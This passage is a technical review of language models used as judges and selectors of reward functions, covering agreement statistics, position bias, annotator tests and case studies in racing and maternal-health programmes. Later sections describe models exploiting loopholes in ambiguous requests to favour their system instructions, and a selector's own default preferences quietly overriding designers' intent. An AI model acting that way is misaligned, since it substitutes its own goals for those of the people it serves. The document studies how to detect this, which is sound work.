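Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a standard way to speed up learning, also leaves it unchanged. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ rates how promising a state is. Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If all the runs start under the same conditions, each total shifts by the same amount on average and the order stays the same. This is useful because reward functions that differ only in these ways have the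 same best policy and should get the same score.

The person doesn't have to rank many runs. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 runs correlated closely with coefficients from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of runs, since a person who ranks only similar ones can miss a fault that appears only in other kinds.

In the grid-world study, the score improved practitioners' choices and cut their average reported workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. With it, they also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time needed to produce the expert's ranking. Three participants chose correctly every time without any help.

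The follow-up study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, from January 2026, used a harder task and real human preferences. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward function for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted. All eleven could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change.

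Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference is large, but the groups were very small. The group without the coefficient had five people and a standard error of 20 points, which is possible only if one person's agents almost always landed on the pad and the other four people's almost never did. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

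### Checking a reward function and checking a selector

A high coefficient means that a reward function orders existing runs as a person would, but it does not guarantee that an agent will learn well from that function. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else may rank every successful run above every failure, yet an agent that never succeeds by chance will learn nothing from it. Training can also lead to behaviour unlike any of the ranked runs. In the follow-up study, the researchers fitted the lander's weights directly to the 148 comparisons using a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained with the resulting reward functions reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the game's standard reward.

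Checking a selector means comparing its ranking of trained policies with people's ranking of the same policies. This check needs to stay separate from scoring a reward function with the coefficient, because a selector can pass even when every candidate is bad, and an unreliable selector doesn't prevent a reward function from scoring well. The racing system, for example, uses the coefficient to compare new reward functions with the language model's own earlier choices, so a high score there shows agreement with the model but not whether the model agrees with people.

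### How much a sample of pairs can tell

Suppose a selector agrees with people on 9 of 10 pairs. The usual 95% interval for a rate $\hat\theta$ from $N$ observations is $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$, which here runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. If the selector had agreed on all ten, the interval would have had no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are too narrow for small samples, and that even with 100 observations a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

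$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 9 out of 10 it runs from 60% to 98%, and for 80 out of 100 from 71% to 87%.

Both formulas assume that the observations are independent, but pairs that share a candidate are not. If a selector overrates one flashy policy out of 20, that mistake can spoil all 19 pairs that include it. The 20 policies make 190 pairs, but these contain far less information than 190 independent tests would. At most ten pairs can be chosen without using any policy twice.

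Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give a correction. Let $y_d$ be 1 if the selector agrees with people on pair $d$ and 0 otherwise, let $e_d$ be the difference between $y_d$ and the agreement rate $\bar y$, and let $D$ be the number of pairs. For an agreement rate, their formula becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{D^2}\left[\sum_d e_d^2 + \sum_d \sum_{d' \in S(d)} e_d e_{d'}\right],$$

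where $S(d)$ is the set of other pairs that share a candidate with $d$. The first sum is what the ordinary calculation uses, and the second accounts for the overlap. For the selector that ranked A, E, D, C, B, each sum comes to 2.4, so the standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.22.

But five candidates are too few for the correction to be reliable. In simulations, Aronow and colleagues found that it worked well with about 50 to 100 units, which here would be policies. With small pools, it is better to test the selector on many unrelated pools and treat each pool as one observation. A designer can then estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing whole pools at random with replacement, recalculating the average each time, and measuring how much the average varies. Landesberg resampled prompts in this way. Several judges' verdicts on the same pair should also be kept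 together when resampling, so adding judges does not add pools.

### People as the yardstick

An agreement rate of 80% may be excellent or poor, depending on how often people agree with each other. Suppose each judge independently gives the majority view of a large group 90% of the time. Two judges will then agree on 82% of pairs, while a selector that always gives the majority view will agree with any one judge on 90%. Even a perfect selector will therefore score below 100%, and it can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A fair evaluation compares the selector with a person who takes the same test.

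*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with human judges by leaving out one judge at a time. For each item, the test checks whether the model or the omitted judge agrees better with the remaining judges. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the judges, after a small allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three judges and 50 to 100 items.

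It also requires the same people to judge every item, which is hard to arrange for a long set of videos. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how agreement among the three changes. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By default, the model may increase disagreement by a tenth. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56 when the model's verdicts are included. The model passes only if the data rule out a larger fall at the 5% level.

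About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. They advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because people then share too little judgement for a model to match. They also caution that a model can pass without reflecting the views of a smaller group of judges. Passing also doesn't reveal whether the remaining disagreements are random or all lean the same way.

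Both tests treat items as independent, but in reward selection the items would be pairs of policies, and pairs from the same pool are not independent. A designer who adapts the tests should therefore resample whole pools, as described above.

### A short protocol

1. Fix the deciding measure and its threshold before collecting anything. For a selector that makes the final choice, the measure should be average regret, and for one that makes a shortlist, how often people's favourite is on it. If the selector is to replace a person, a reasonable threshold is that its regret is at most a tenth higher than that of a judge left out in turn. If it is to replace a hastily written metric, it only has to beat that metric.
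2. Collect pools of about five plausible candidates from as many separate tasks or briefs as the budget allows. Have at least three people compare every pair blind, on the same seeds and with draws allowed, and ask them to rate each policy as well.
3. Run the selector with exactly the brief and outcome summaries that it will have in use.
4. Report regret, top-choice agreement, tau-b within pools and the share of ties, with intervals that treat each pool as one observation. Give the same figures for the left-out judges and for random picks.
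5. Judge the selector by the unfavourable end of its interval. If that end misses the threshold, keep the choice with people or collect more pools.

A test with 100 pools of five would need 500 trained policies and, with three judges, 3,000 comparisons, which would take 50 hours of viewing at a minute each. A smaller test can still show whether a selector does better than chance. If a selector finds people's favourite in 18 of 30 pools, the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 75%, well above the 20% expected by chance. But that interval is too wide to tell whether the selector does as well as a person who finds the favourite 70% of the time.

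## How closely models' choices have matched people's

The closest thing to such a test in reward design is a much smaller one in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Ma and colleagues wanted an agent that could compete with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward function experts had refined over time. They gave their system a deliberately vague instruction, to avoid imposing their own idea of a good reward function: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

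In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, a filter discarded five, and the system trained an agent on each of the rest. GPT-4.1 then compared the five agents in all ten pairs. One of the researchers wrote comments on the winner, and GPT-4o used those comments in the next round.

### The racing study

Each recorded race lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but the system used only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ended sooner. It split this portion into 15-second clips. For each clip, GPT-4.1 received video frames from both agents and the game's data for every frame, then wrote a description comparing the two agents. A language model then read all the descriptions and chose the better agent, with no option to call a draw.

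To compare the model with people, Ma and colleagues picked ten rounds at random. Each round had five agents, which made ten pairs per round and 100 in all. Ten people who knew the game read the brief and judged 20 to 30 pairs each, without knowing which agent was which. At least two people judged each pair.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with game data and video | 74.1% |
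| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

If the 100 pairs were independent, the Wilson interval around 74.1% would run from 65% to 82%. But many of the pairs share an agent, and at most 20 are fully separate. With 20 observations, the interval would run from 52% to 88%. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two. The model very likely did better than a coin toss, but both intervals include 78.5%, so the results don't show whether it did worse than a person.

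Ma and colleagues treat the 78.5% agreement between people as an upper bound for the model, but a judge who reliably sides with the majority could exceed it. If each person gives the majority view with the same probability on every pair, independently of the others, that probability would have to be about 88% for two people to agree 78.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a model that agrees with individuals 74.1% of the time would give the majority view on about 82% of pairs.

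Designers most want to know how often the model's first choice was also people's first choice. Ma and colleagues show this only in a chart, and write only that the model tends to pick agents people favour. Ten sets would in any case be too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the two choices had matched in seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 89%.

The people in this test judged from video alone, and when the model was also given only video, it agreed with them only 63.0% of the time. Most of its success therefore depended on the game's data, which a simulator can supply but a camera filming a real robot can't. The ten people also hadn't written the brief, so their verdicts show how players in general read a phrase like "good sportsmanship". A designer with something more specific in mind might have ranked the agents differently.

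The people and the model were also judging partly trained agents. The system trained an agent with each candidate reward function for 300 epochs (an epoch is 6,000 training steps) and ran the full 1,500 epochs only for the final reward function. Nobody checked whether the best agent at 300 epochs would still be the best at 1,500.

### What the final agents can and cannot show

Ma and colleagues ran the whole system ten times and checked the final agents against two limits, one on time spent touching other cars and one on time spent off the course. They set each limit at the worst value among five GT Sophy agents. All ten final agents met both limits, and three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

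In another ten runs, a language model wrote the comments on each round's winner in place of the researcher. Only three of the ten final agents met the limits. Chance would produce a gap that large between two sets of ten runs about three times in a thousand. GPT-4.1 chose the winners in both sets and only the source of the feedback changed, so the result is not evidence against model selection.

Even as a test of feedback, the comparison put the model at a disadvantage. The model was instructed to describe the agent's behaviour objectively, without saying whether it was good or bad, whereas the researcher could have written that the car was hitting its rivals too often.

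A third set of runs bears more directly on selection. The system wrote one reward function per round and trained an agent with it, so it had the researcher's comments but no candidates to choose among. Eight of the ten final agents met the limits and one beat GT Sophy. With the full system, all ten met the limits and three beat GT Sophy, but differences of two runs in ten could easily be luck. Ma and colleagues also did not try a version that trained five agents and picked one at random, which would have shown how much the model's choices added.

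The filter that discards half the reward functions before training also relies on the model's past choices, through the trajectory alignment coefficient. Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 comparisons from the ten main runs and tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two reward functions would produce the agent that the model preferred. It took about 100 comparisons for the coefficient to predict clearly better than chance. A single run collected ten per round for four rounds, so its last filtering step could use only 30. The researchers conclude that the filter probably did little for their results. It might help more in a longer search, or in one that starts with existing comparisons.

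### Choosing from a long list

Judging a racing agent requires watching it, but many outcome summaries are tables of numbers, like those given to the Decision-Language Model. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can pick from a long table when a person has described what they want. The four sets of options were 903 flights from Chicago to New York, 216 flights from Ithaca to Reston, 77 pairs of headphones, and 4,938 timetables for a university's final exams. The timetables are the closest to reward selection because an optimiser had already removed every dominated option, leaving only trade-offs.

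For each set, one person with experience of the task wrote down their priorities and then ranked between 11 and 16 of the best options. The model saw the priorities but not the ranking. Jovine and colleagues tried two methods, each with 25 calls to a model:

- In the tournament, the model picks a favourite from each of 24 random batches of up to 32 options, and then picks a winner from those favourites.
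- In the weighting method, the model gives each attribute a weight, looks at the option with the highest weighted sum, and revises the weights.

Both methods were run 40 times with Llama 3.3 70B and 40 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They generally did better than three baselines: picking options at random, taking a plain average of the attributes, and asking the model to rank the whole list at once.

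Four other people also received the written priorities and could sort and filter the options. The best of the four did very well, but many of the group's first choices were not on the expert's list. The model chose options on the list more consistently, though it may have been worse at the finest trade-offs. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results fit the earlier argument that anyone working from someone else's brief has to guess at part of it.

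Jovine and colleagues score a choice by dividing its rank by the number of options, and every option the expert did not rank gets the average of the remaining ranks. For the exam timetables, the expert's first choice scores 0.0002, the eleventh scores 0.002, and everything else scores 0.50, including any good timetable the expert did not rank. The score therefore shows little more than whether the model picked one of the 11 timetables on the expert's list.

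The weighting method struggled when the person's wishes did not fit a weighted sum. To measure the fit, Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how many put one of the expert's listed options first. The share was 34% for the flights to Reston but only 0.15% for the exam timetables. Hard requirements, such as headphones that must last at least 30 hours on a charge, were part of the trouble, because a weighted sum lets a low price make up for a short battery life. When the researchers softened the headphone request, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4% and the weighting method did much better, while the tournament did about equally well with both requests. A selector that can trade away a firm limit is therefore a poor choice for designers who have one, such as a limit on how hard a care robot may press.

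Deleting the priorities, which left only a role ("you are a university registrar") and definitions of the attributes, made Llama's tournament picks worse on all four sets but hardly changed Gemini's results in most cases. Gemini had apparently been choosing what most people would want from a flight or a timetable, which was often close to what the expert wanted. High agreement with a person is therefore weak evidence that a model followed that person's priorities, unless the test also includes a run without them.

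### Newer models and robot videos

More recent work has tested models on recordings of robots. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared policies from different robot-control models rather than from different reward functions, but the task was still to pick the better policy, as in reward selection. Eight small open models examined videos of two policies attempting the same task, described how smoothly each robot moved and how far it got, then chose between the descriptions. Three people judged 200 pairs, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

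The models agreed with that verdict 82.9% of the time on a standard collection of simulated tasks. On seven tabletop tasks, in a simulator matched to a real robot, they agreed 90.9% of the time. (The paper gives this average as 91.9%, but the eight figures in its table average 90.9%.)

These figures are well above the 74.1% from the racing game, but the tabletop comparisons were often easy. Three of the six policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of real trials and the other three in 2% to 7%, so nine of the 15 possible pairs matched a good policy with a very poor one. Each task also had a clear success condition, such as the ball being in the cup. A majority verdict is also easier to match than a single person's, because it averages out some individual mistakes.

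When the criterion is clear, the best current models come close to matching people's judgements. In *R³* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, three people and three models graded 100 responses for how well they matched the correct meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the people's majority grade 93 times, compared with 94.7 times for the average person, whose figure was raised by their own grade counting toward the majority. Agreement is weaker when the judgement requires finer distinctions. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) reports that its model judges agreed closely with each other on simple robot tasks but varied more on tasks that involved contact, stacking or soft objects.

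### The order of the options

Some judges favour whichever option they see first, or second, regardless of quality. The racing system collected ten verdicts for ten pairs, so it judged each pair in only one order. If such a system always shows the lower-numbered candidate first, candidate 1 comes first in all four of its comparisons and candidate 5 never does. A judge with a slight bias towards the first option would then favour candidate 1 in every round.

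How much the order of the answers affects a verdict depends heavily on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Some newer models still have this bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 verdicts that depended on the order and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908, of which 87% went to the summary shown second. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges. Those models also gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time when asked again, although the length of an answer could still sway them.

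Order effects that run in opposite directions on different questions can cancel out in an average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of the racing system's judge, preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly more than half. But the study found significant order effects on 24 of the 29 individual questions. A better check is to swap the answers in each pair and count how many verdicts change.

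Swapping the order of two options changes a model's choice more often when the comparison is close or subjective. When Wang and colleagues swapped their robot videos, the models kept the same favourite 91.5% of the time, and their slight lean towards the first video appeared mainly in near-ties. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, a judgement that depends on taste and has no success condition. Swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% for the most stable model. Reward selection is likely to resemble the robot videos in early rounds, when many candidates fail, and the advertising answers in later rounds, when the remaining candidates are all fairly good.

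The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops either candidate from gaining an advantage, but it has a cost that *OSCAR* (2026) points out: the judge can look less able to tell good from bad than it really is. Suppose $d$ is how strongly the judge favours candidate A on merit and $b$ is its pull towards whatever comes first. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the average chance of choosing A over the two orders is

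$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big].$$

Without a position effect, $d = 0.85$ means the judge picks A 70% of the time. With $b = 2$, it picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 24% when A comes second, which averages to 59%. A is still ahead, but the designer needs many more verdicts to be sure.

### What the judge sees

The racing model did best with both data and video, and other work also suggests that a fuller view of behaviour helps. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 pairs of websites and small applications that language models had built. For each pair, a user had written the request, tried both results for at least a minute and voted for one. The researchers then asked models to predict the votes, showing them each pair in both orders. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time with the code alone, 67.6% with the code and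 a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also had a recording of another model clicking, typing and playing through each application.

The gains were largest for simulations and games, where much of the quality depends on how things move. In a separate test on games, Chi and colleagues trained judges that were given no code and predicted 64.4% of votes from a single frame, 67.8% from four frames and 69.3% from 26 frames. A sharper screenshot made almost no difference. It is also hard to tell from code which features are broken. GPT-5.6 Sol was given a list of features that users had either complained about or confirmed as fixed. It identified 63% of the broken features from the code and 71% when it could play the game. It identified about nine in ten of the working features either way.

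Giving a model more material doesn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging the same pairs of websites, did about as well with code alone as with any other material, perhaps because it reads code well and makes poor use of images. The quality of the recording also mattered. When a weaker model explored the games, the trained judges' accuracy fell by about three percentage points. An outcome summary can fail in the same way if the recorded runs never reach the situation where two policies differ.

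RDA's judge receives the images along with the candidate reward function and its values at each step, and it is instructed to cite those values when it marks a subtask. A reward function that overstates progress can therefore mislead the judge, because its inflated values are used as evidence. Lee and colleagues found that analysing the recorded runs in this way raised the faithfulness score from 0.35 to 0.82, averaged over two tasks, so the method clearly helps, at least by another model's assessment. A designer who copies the method could give the judge the images and some independent measurements, and reserve the reward values for the model that revises the code.

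### What carries over to reward functions

The lessons about procedure from text and websites carry over fairly well to reward functions. Any judge that reads two options in sequence can favour one position, whether the options are essays or descriptions of robots, and swapping them takes only one more call to the model. The bias towards longer answers may carry over too, because the racing system and Wang and colleagues both turn video into text before the final choice. An agent with an eventful run may get a longer description than one that drives well without incident. The case for showing behaviour instead of code should be even stronger for reward functions, because their effects also depend on training.

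The percentages don't carry over to judging policies. A model judging text can read the whole answer, but one judging policies sees only a few recordings, and a policy behaves differently each time it runs. The racing judge saw only the opening minutes, so a collision on the last lap could not have affected its choice. A wrong choice of reward function also becomes the starting point for the next round, whereas a wrong verdict on a website spoils only one prediction.

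The website study is the better guide in one respect, because its voters had written the requests themselves. Its 69.1% therefore measures agreement with the people whose wishes counted, while the racing study measured agreement with people who had read the brief but not written it.

None of these studies combined the three features at issue in the dispute over model selection: a task without an obvious metric, a ranking of the candidates by the people who set the task, and a current model as the selector. The racing study had a suitable task, but its selector is now several generations old. Wang and colleagues' tasks all had a success check, and the 150 sets of candidates that Cardenoso and Caarls used to test LEARN-Opt had human-written metrics rather than human rankings. Ma and colleagues also tried two briefs that would suit an experiment combining all three features, one for racing in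 reverse and one for drifting as much as possible while otherwise racing normally. They ran each once and were satisfied with the behaviour, but they did not compare the model's choices with people's.

Training time is one obstacle to the larger test proposed earlier. Fully training a GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so training a candidate for a fifth as long takes about two days. The test's 500 policies would occupy that equipment for nearly three years, so it makes sense to start with a less demanding simulator. But the racing study's main runs had already produced 40 sets of five agents, and people judged only ten of those sets. Judging the other 30 would have needed no new training. Once people have ranked a collection of recordings, researchers can test each new model on it and pay only for the model's calls.

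## Whether the model's own preferences replace the designers'

An agreement rate measures how often a model disagrees with people, but not what the disagreements have in common. Scattered mistakes make a search less efficient, but if the mistakes all favour the same kind of policy, they push the search towards it, and the trained agent can then reflect the model's default preference where the designers wanted something else.

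### How a default preference takes hold

A model's own preferences could replace the designers' where the brief leaves something out. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that no prompt can specify every detail, and that models may fill in the rest from patterns in their training data. A model acting as a judge usually has to name a single winner, so it can't leave the point open. Models also tend to settle open questions when nothing forces them to. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash responded to ambiguous social situations, and only nine of their 72 responses preserved the uncertainty.

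Other instructions can also affect how a model interprets a vague brief. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that models with competing goals interpreted ambiguous user requests in ways that suited their system instructions, which a developer provides before the user's request. A selector whose system instructions mention keeping costs down might therefore interpret a vague brief as a request for the cheaper policy.

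One such choice does limited damage, but a search builds on earlier choices. The Decision-Language Model puts each winner into the next prompt as one of the model's best previous attempts, so a default preference also influences which candidates the model writes next. Other systems train a second model on the first model's choices, and the second model can then write the same preference into its own reward functions. The designers may never notice, because the preference often fills a gap they hadn't thought about, such as the groups that a request to the health programme doesn't mention.

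### The "Technically Challenged" request

Behari and colleagues left a large gap of this kind in one of the 16 requests they tested. They asked the system to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that might put mothers at risk, and to give those mothers slight preference. They had in mind mothers who use a husband's or family member's phone, but didn't specify this in the request.

The researchers print two of the reward functions that Gemini Pro wrote. The first, from a single attempt, gives extra reward for mothers who cannot read, who use a husband's phone, or who prefer evening calls. The second, written after reflection, favours mothers who use a husband's phone and who registered through an NGO, through ARMMAN itself or through a health centre. The registration condition probably excludes nobody, since those three routes account for all the benefit in the printed outcome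 summaries. Omitting mothers who use a family member's phone is a more serious error.

On average, only 4% of the features in the model's first attempts also appeared in the researchers' function, and reflection raised this to 6%. These figures overstate the problem. Even a plainly worded request to favour women without their own phone, which had the same reference function, reached only 7% and 11%. A reward function that picked out those women by excluding phone owners would favour the right group without using either of the expected features. The ambiguous request also performed much better than its feature overlap would imply, scoring 0.79 at first and 0.92 after reflection on the scale where 1 matches the researchers' function. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model had found other features that correlate with the right ones.

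In the printed example of the selection step, the model chose between two candidate reward functions. One favoured mothers aged 31 to 50 who used someone else's phone. The other gave 5 extra points for ages 10 to 20, 4 for ages 21 to 30, 3 for speaking Gujarati and 2 for using a family member's phone. The model picked the second, which the researchers say does not match what they wanted.

No share differed by much more than one percentage point between the two summaries, however. Mothers using a husband's or family member's phone received 65.3% of the benefit under the first candidate and 66.2% under the second, so the model's pick was marginally better for the intended group. The model had almost no basis for its choice except the code, the order of the candidates and its own assumptions about who has trouble with phones.

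In this case the model fills a gap, but it does so in different ways. The printed functions depend on literacy and call times, then on registration, then on youth and language. A default preference would replace the designers' intent only if the model kept choosing functions that use the same features, and checking that would require counting the features in the chosen functions across all 200 runs.

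### Why the agreement rate can't tell taste from noise

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what a consistent preference would do. Suppose each candidate has two independent qualities: $i$, how well it serves the designers' intent, and $t$, how much it has of something the selector happens to like. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and the selector scores each candidate as

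$$s = i + k\,t.$$

The number $k$ sets the strength of the selector's taste. The correlation between score and intent is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, and the selector orders a random pair of candidates as the designers would with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

At $k = 1$, $\rho$ is 0.707 and the agreement rate is 75%, close to the racing judge's 74%. But the score weights taste and intent equally, so the winner stands out equally on both.

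Now replace taste with random noise of the same size, drawn afresh for each judgement. The agreement rate is still 75%. The table gives the winner's average intent and taste, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

| Selector | Agreement rate | Intent, 5 candidates | Taste, 5 candidates | Intent, 20 candidates | Taste, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 100% | 1.16 | 0 | 1.87 | 0 |
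| Taste, $k = 1$ | 75% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Noise of the same size | 75% | 0.82 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |

(The first row is the expected maximum of 5 or 20 standard normal draws, and multiplying it by 0.707 gives the other figures.)

Both faulty selectors fall equally short of what the designers want, so neither the agreement rate nor the average regret distinguishes them. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, and five new candidates vary around it as before, then after five rounds the selector with its own preference has moved the policy 4.1 standard deviations towards what the designers want and 4.1 towards what it prefers. With the noisy selector, the quality the other selector prefers rises in some searches and falls in others, and its average change is zero.

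Searching 20 candidates instead of 5 strengthens both effects, finding policies that suit the designers better but also policies that suit the selector's own preferences better. The second effect matters only if the designers care about $t$, as they would if $t$ were how hard a care robot presses.

Asking the selector several times helps only with noise. Averaging nine independent judgements cuts the noise to a third and raises the agreement rate from 75% to 90%, but the rate stays at 75% if all nine reflect the same preference.

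### When the model's choices become training data

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how a model learns to write reward functions from another model's unreliable judgements. The setup resembled that of the fine-tuning study described earlier. The researchers used 190 requests to the health programme, with 20 reward functions written for each. GPT-4o mini judged 9,500 pairs of these functions ten times each, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, on its verdicts.

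The standard training method treats the recorded preferences as correct. The new method, DPO-PRO, allows for error. If the judge preferred the first reward function in a share $q$ of its ten verdicts, DPO-PRO trains against the least favourable share $p$ that satisfies

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\rho$ (unrelated to the correlation above) controls how cautious the method is, and Kim and colleagues set it to 0.1. When the judge splits five to five, $p$ can differ from $q$ by at most 0.16. The limit falls to 0.09 when the judge splits nine to one, and to zero when it gives the same verdict ten times. DPO-PRO therefore guards against inconsistent verdicts but would not correct a strong default preference, because that would produce unanimous ones.

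To test the method, the researchers trained models on the original preferences and on a version with 30% random reversals. GPT-4o mini then compared each new reward function's policy with the policy from a reward function in the training data. The new one won this often:

| Training preferences | Standard method | Earlier robust method (DrDPO) | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
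| With 30% reversed | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO did best with the corrupted preferences and worst with the original ones. Both robust methods improved when the data got worse, which is odd, and Kim and colleagues give no margins of error, so the ranking of the methods may not be reliable. The experiment also added only random reversals, like the noise in the illustration, and no errors biased in one direction.

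Such a bias in the original data would also have gone undetected, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the training preferences and graded the results. If GPT-4o mini takes "young" to include "poorly educated", the small model learns that interpretation from the training data and then gets a good grade for it.

The researchers' own examples suggest this concern is realistic. When asked to favour young and elderly mothers, the standard method produced a reward function with 3 extra points for the two youngest age groups and the oldest one, 2 for low education and 1 for low income. DPO-PRO dropped the income bonus but kept the one for education. Both functions therefore give extra reward for a 35-year-old who left school early, even though the request was about age. Kim and colleagues regard education and income as indirect signs of youth, and consider DPO-PRO's version more cautious because it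 is narrower.

Narrower readings can still be wrong. For a request about midday calls, the standard method favoured two time slots, 10:30 to 12:30 and 12:30 to 3:00. DPO-PRO kept only the later slot, which doesn't include noon.

Behari and colleagues avoided this problem by grading reward functions against reference functions they wrote by hand. This comparison can reveal a bias in the judge if whoever writes the references doesn't share it.

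### Testing for a default preference

The most direct test is to remove the designers' brief, keep the rest of the prompt, and see what the model chooses. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test with GPT-3 in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They gave the model the four possible outcomes of a simple two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked it to name those that met an objective, such as equal payoffs or the highest total. For comparison, they used another prompt that asked only which outcomes the players should select.

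The model's answers were correct 61% of the time with the objective and 19% without it, while random answers would have averaged 12.5%. Agents trained on these answers chose a correct outcome 88% of the time with the objective and 54% without it, but this is an easier standard because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome. Kwon and colleagues describe the answers without an objective as close to random, with invented payoffs and incoherent reasoning. GPT-3 apparently had no clear preference that could replace the designers', perhaps because it couldn't follow the games. A current model would probably reason coherently about them, so a consistent preference would be more likely to appear.

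Accuracy alone isn't enough for this test, because a model that always favours the same outcome could score as badly as one that guesses. The designer also needs to look at what the model picks. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) compares the choices models made without a goal with those they made under several explicit goals. GPT-4o's default choices were closest to those it made when told to be informative (a correlation of 0.99). Llama 3.3 70B's were closest to those it made when told to balance being informative with social considerations (0.80). A designer could likewise compare a selector's default picks with those it makes when told to aim for speed, safety or equal treatment.

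A default that shows up in this test may be harmless. When Jovine and colleagues removed the written priorities from their selection tasks, Gemini's default mostly seemed harmless.

The designer can learn more by reversing the brief, keeping the same candidates and outcome summaries but asking for the opposite, such as the youngest mothers instead of the oldest. In the illustration, the score changes from $i + kt$ to $-i + kt$. Half the difference between the two scores is the intent, $i$, and half their sum is the taste term, $kt$. The test separates taste from noise even if the selector gives only verdicts. A perfect selector would reverse its verdict on every pair. At $k = 1$, a selector with a taste and a noisy one both agree with the designers on 75% of pairs, but the first would reverse its verdict on 50% of pairs and the second on 67%.

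Kwon and colleagues did something similar with ten people. Each person chose a negotiating style and picked three sample negotiations that did or didn't show it, with a short explanation for each. The researchers trained one agent with these examples and another with the yes and no labels swapped. Users rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first 3.72 and the second 1.56. If GPT-3 had been following its own idea of good negotiation, the two agents would have behaved much more alike. But each user's preference was clear from the examples, so the test doesn't show what GPT-3 would have done with vague instructions.

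Some briefs have no useful opposite. For example, a model asked to choose the least safe driver may refuse, or it may have strong preferences about that request that don't affect its choice when asked for the safest.

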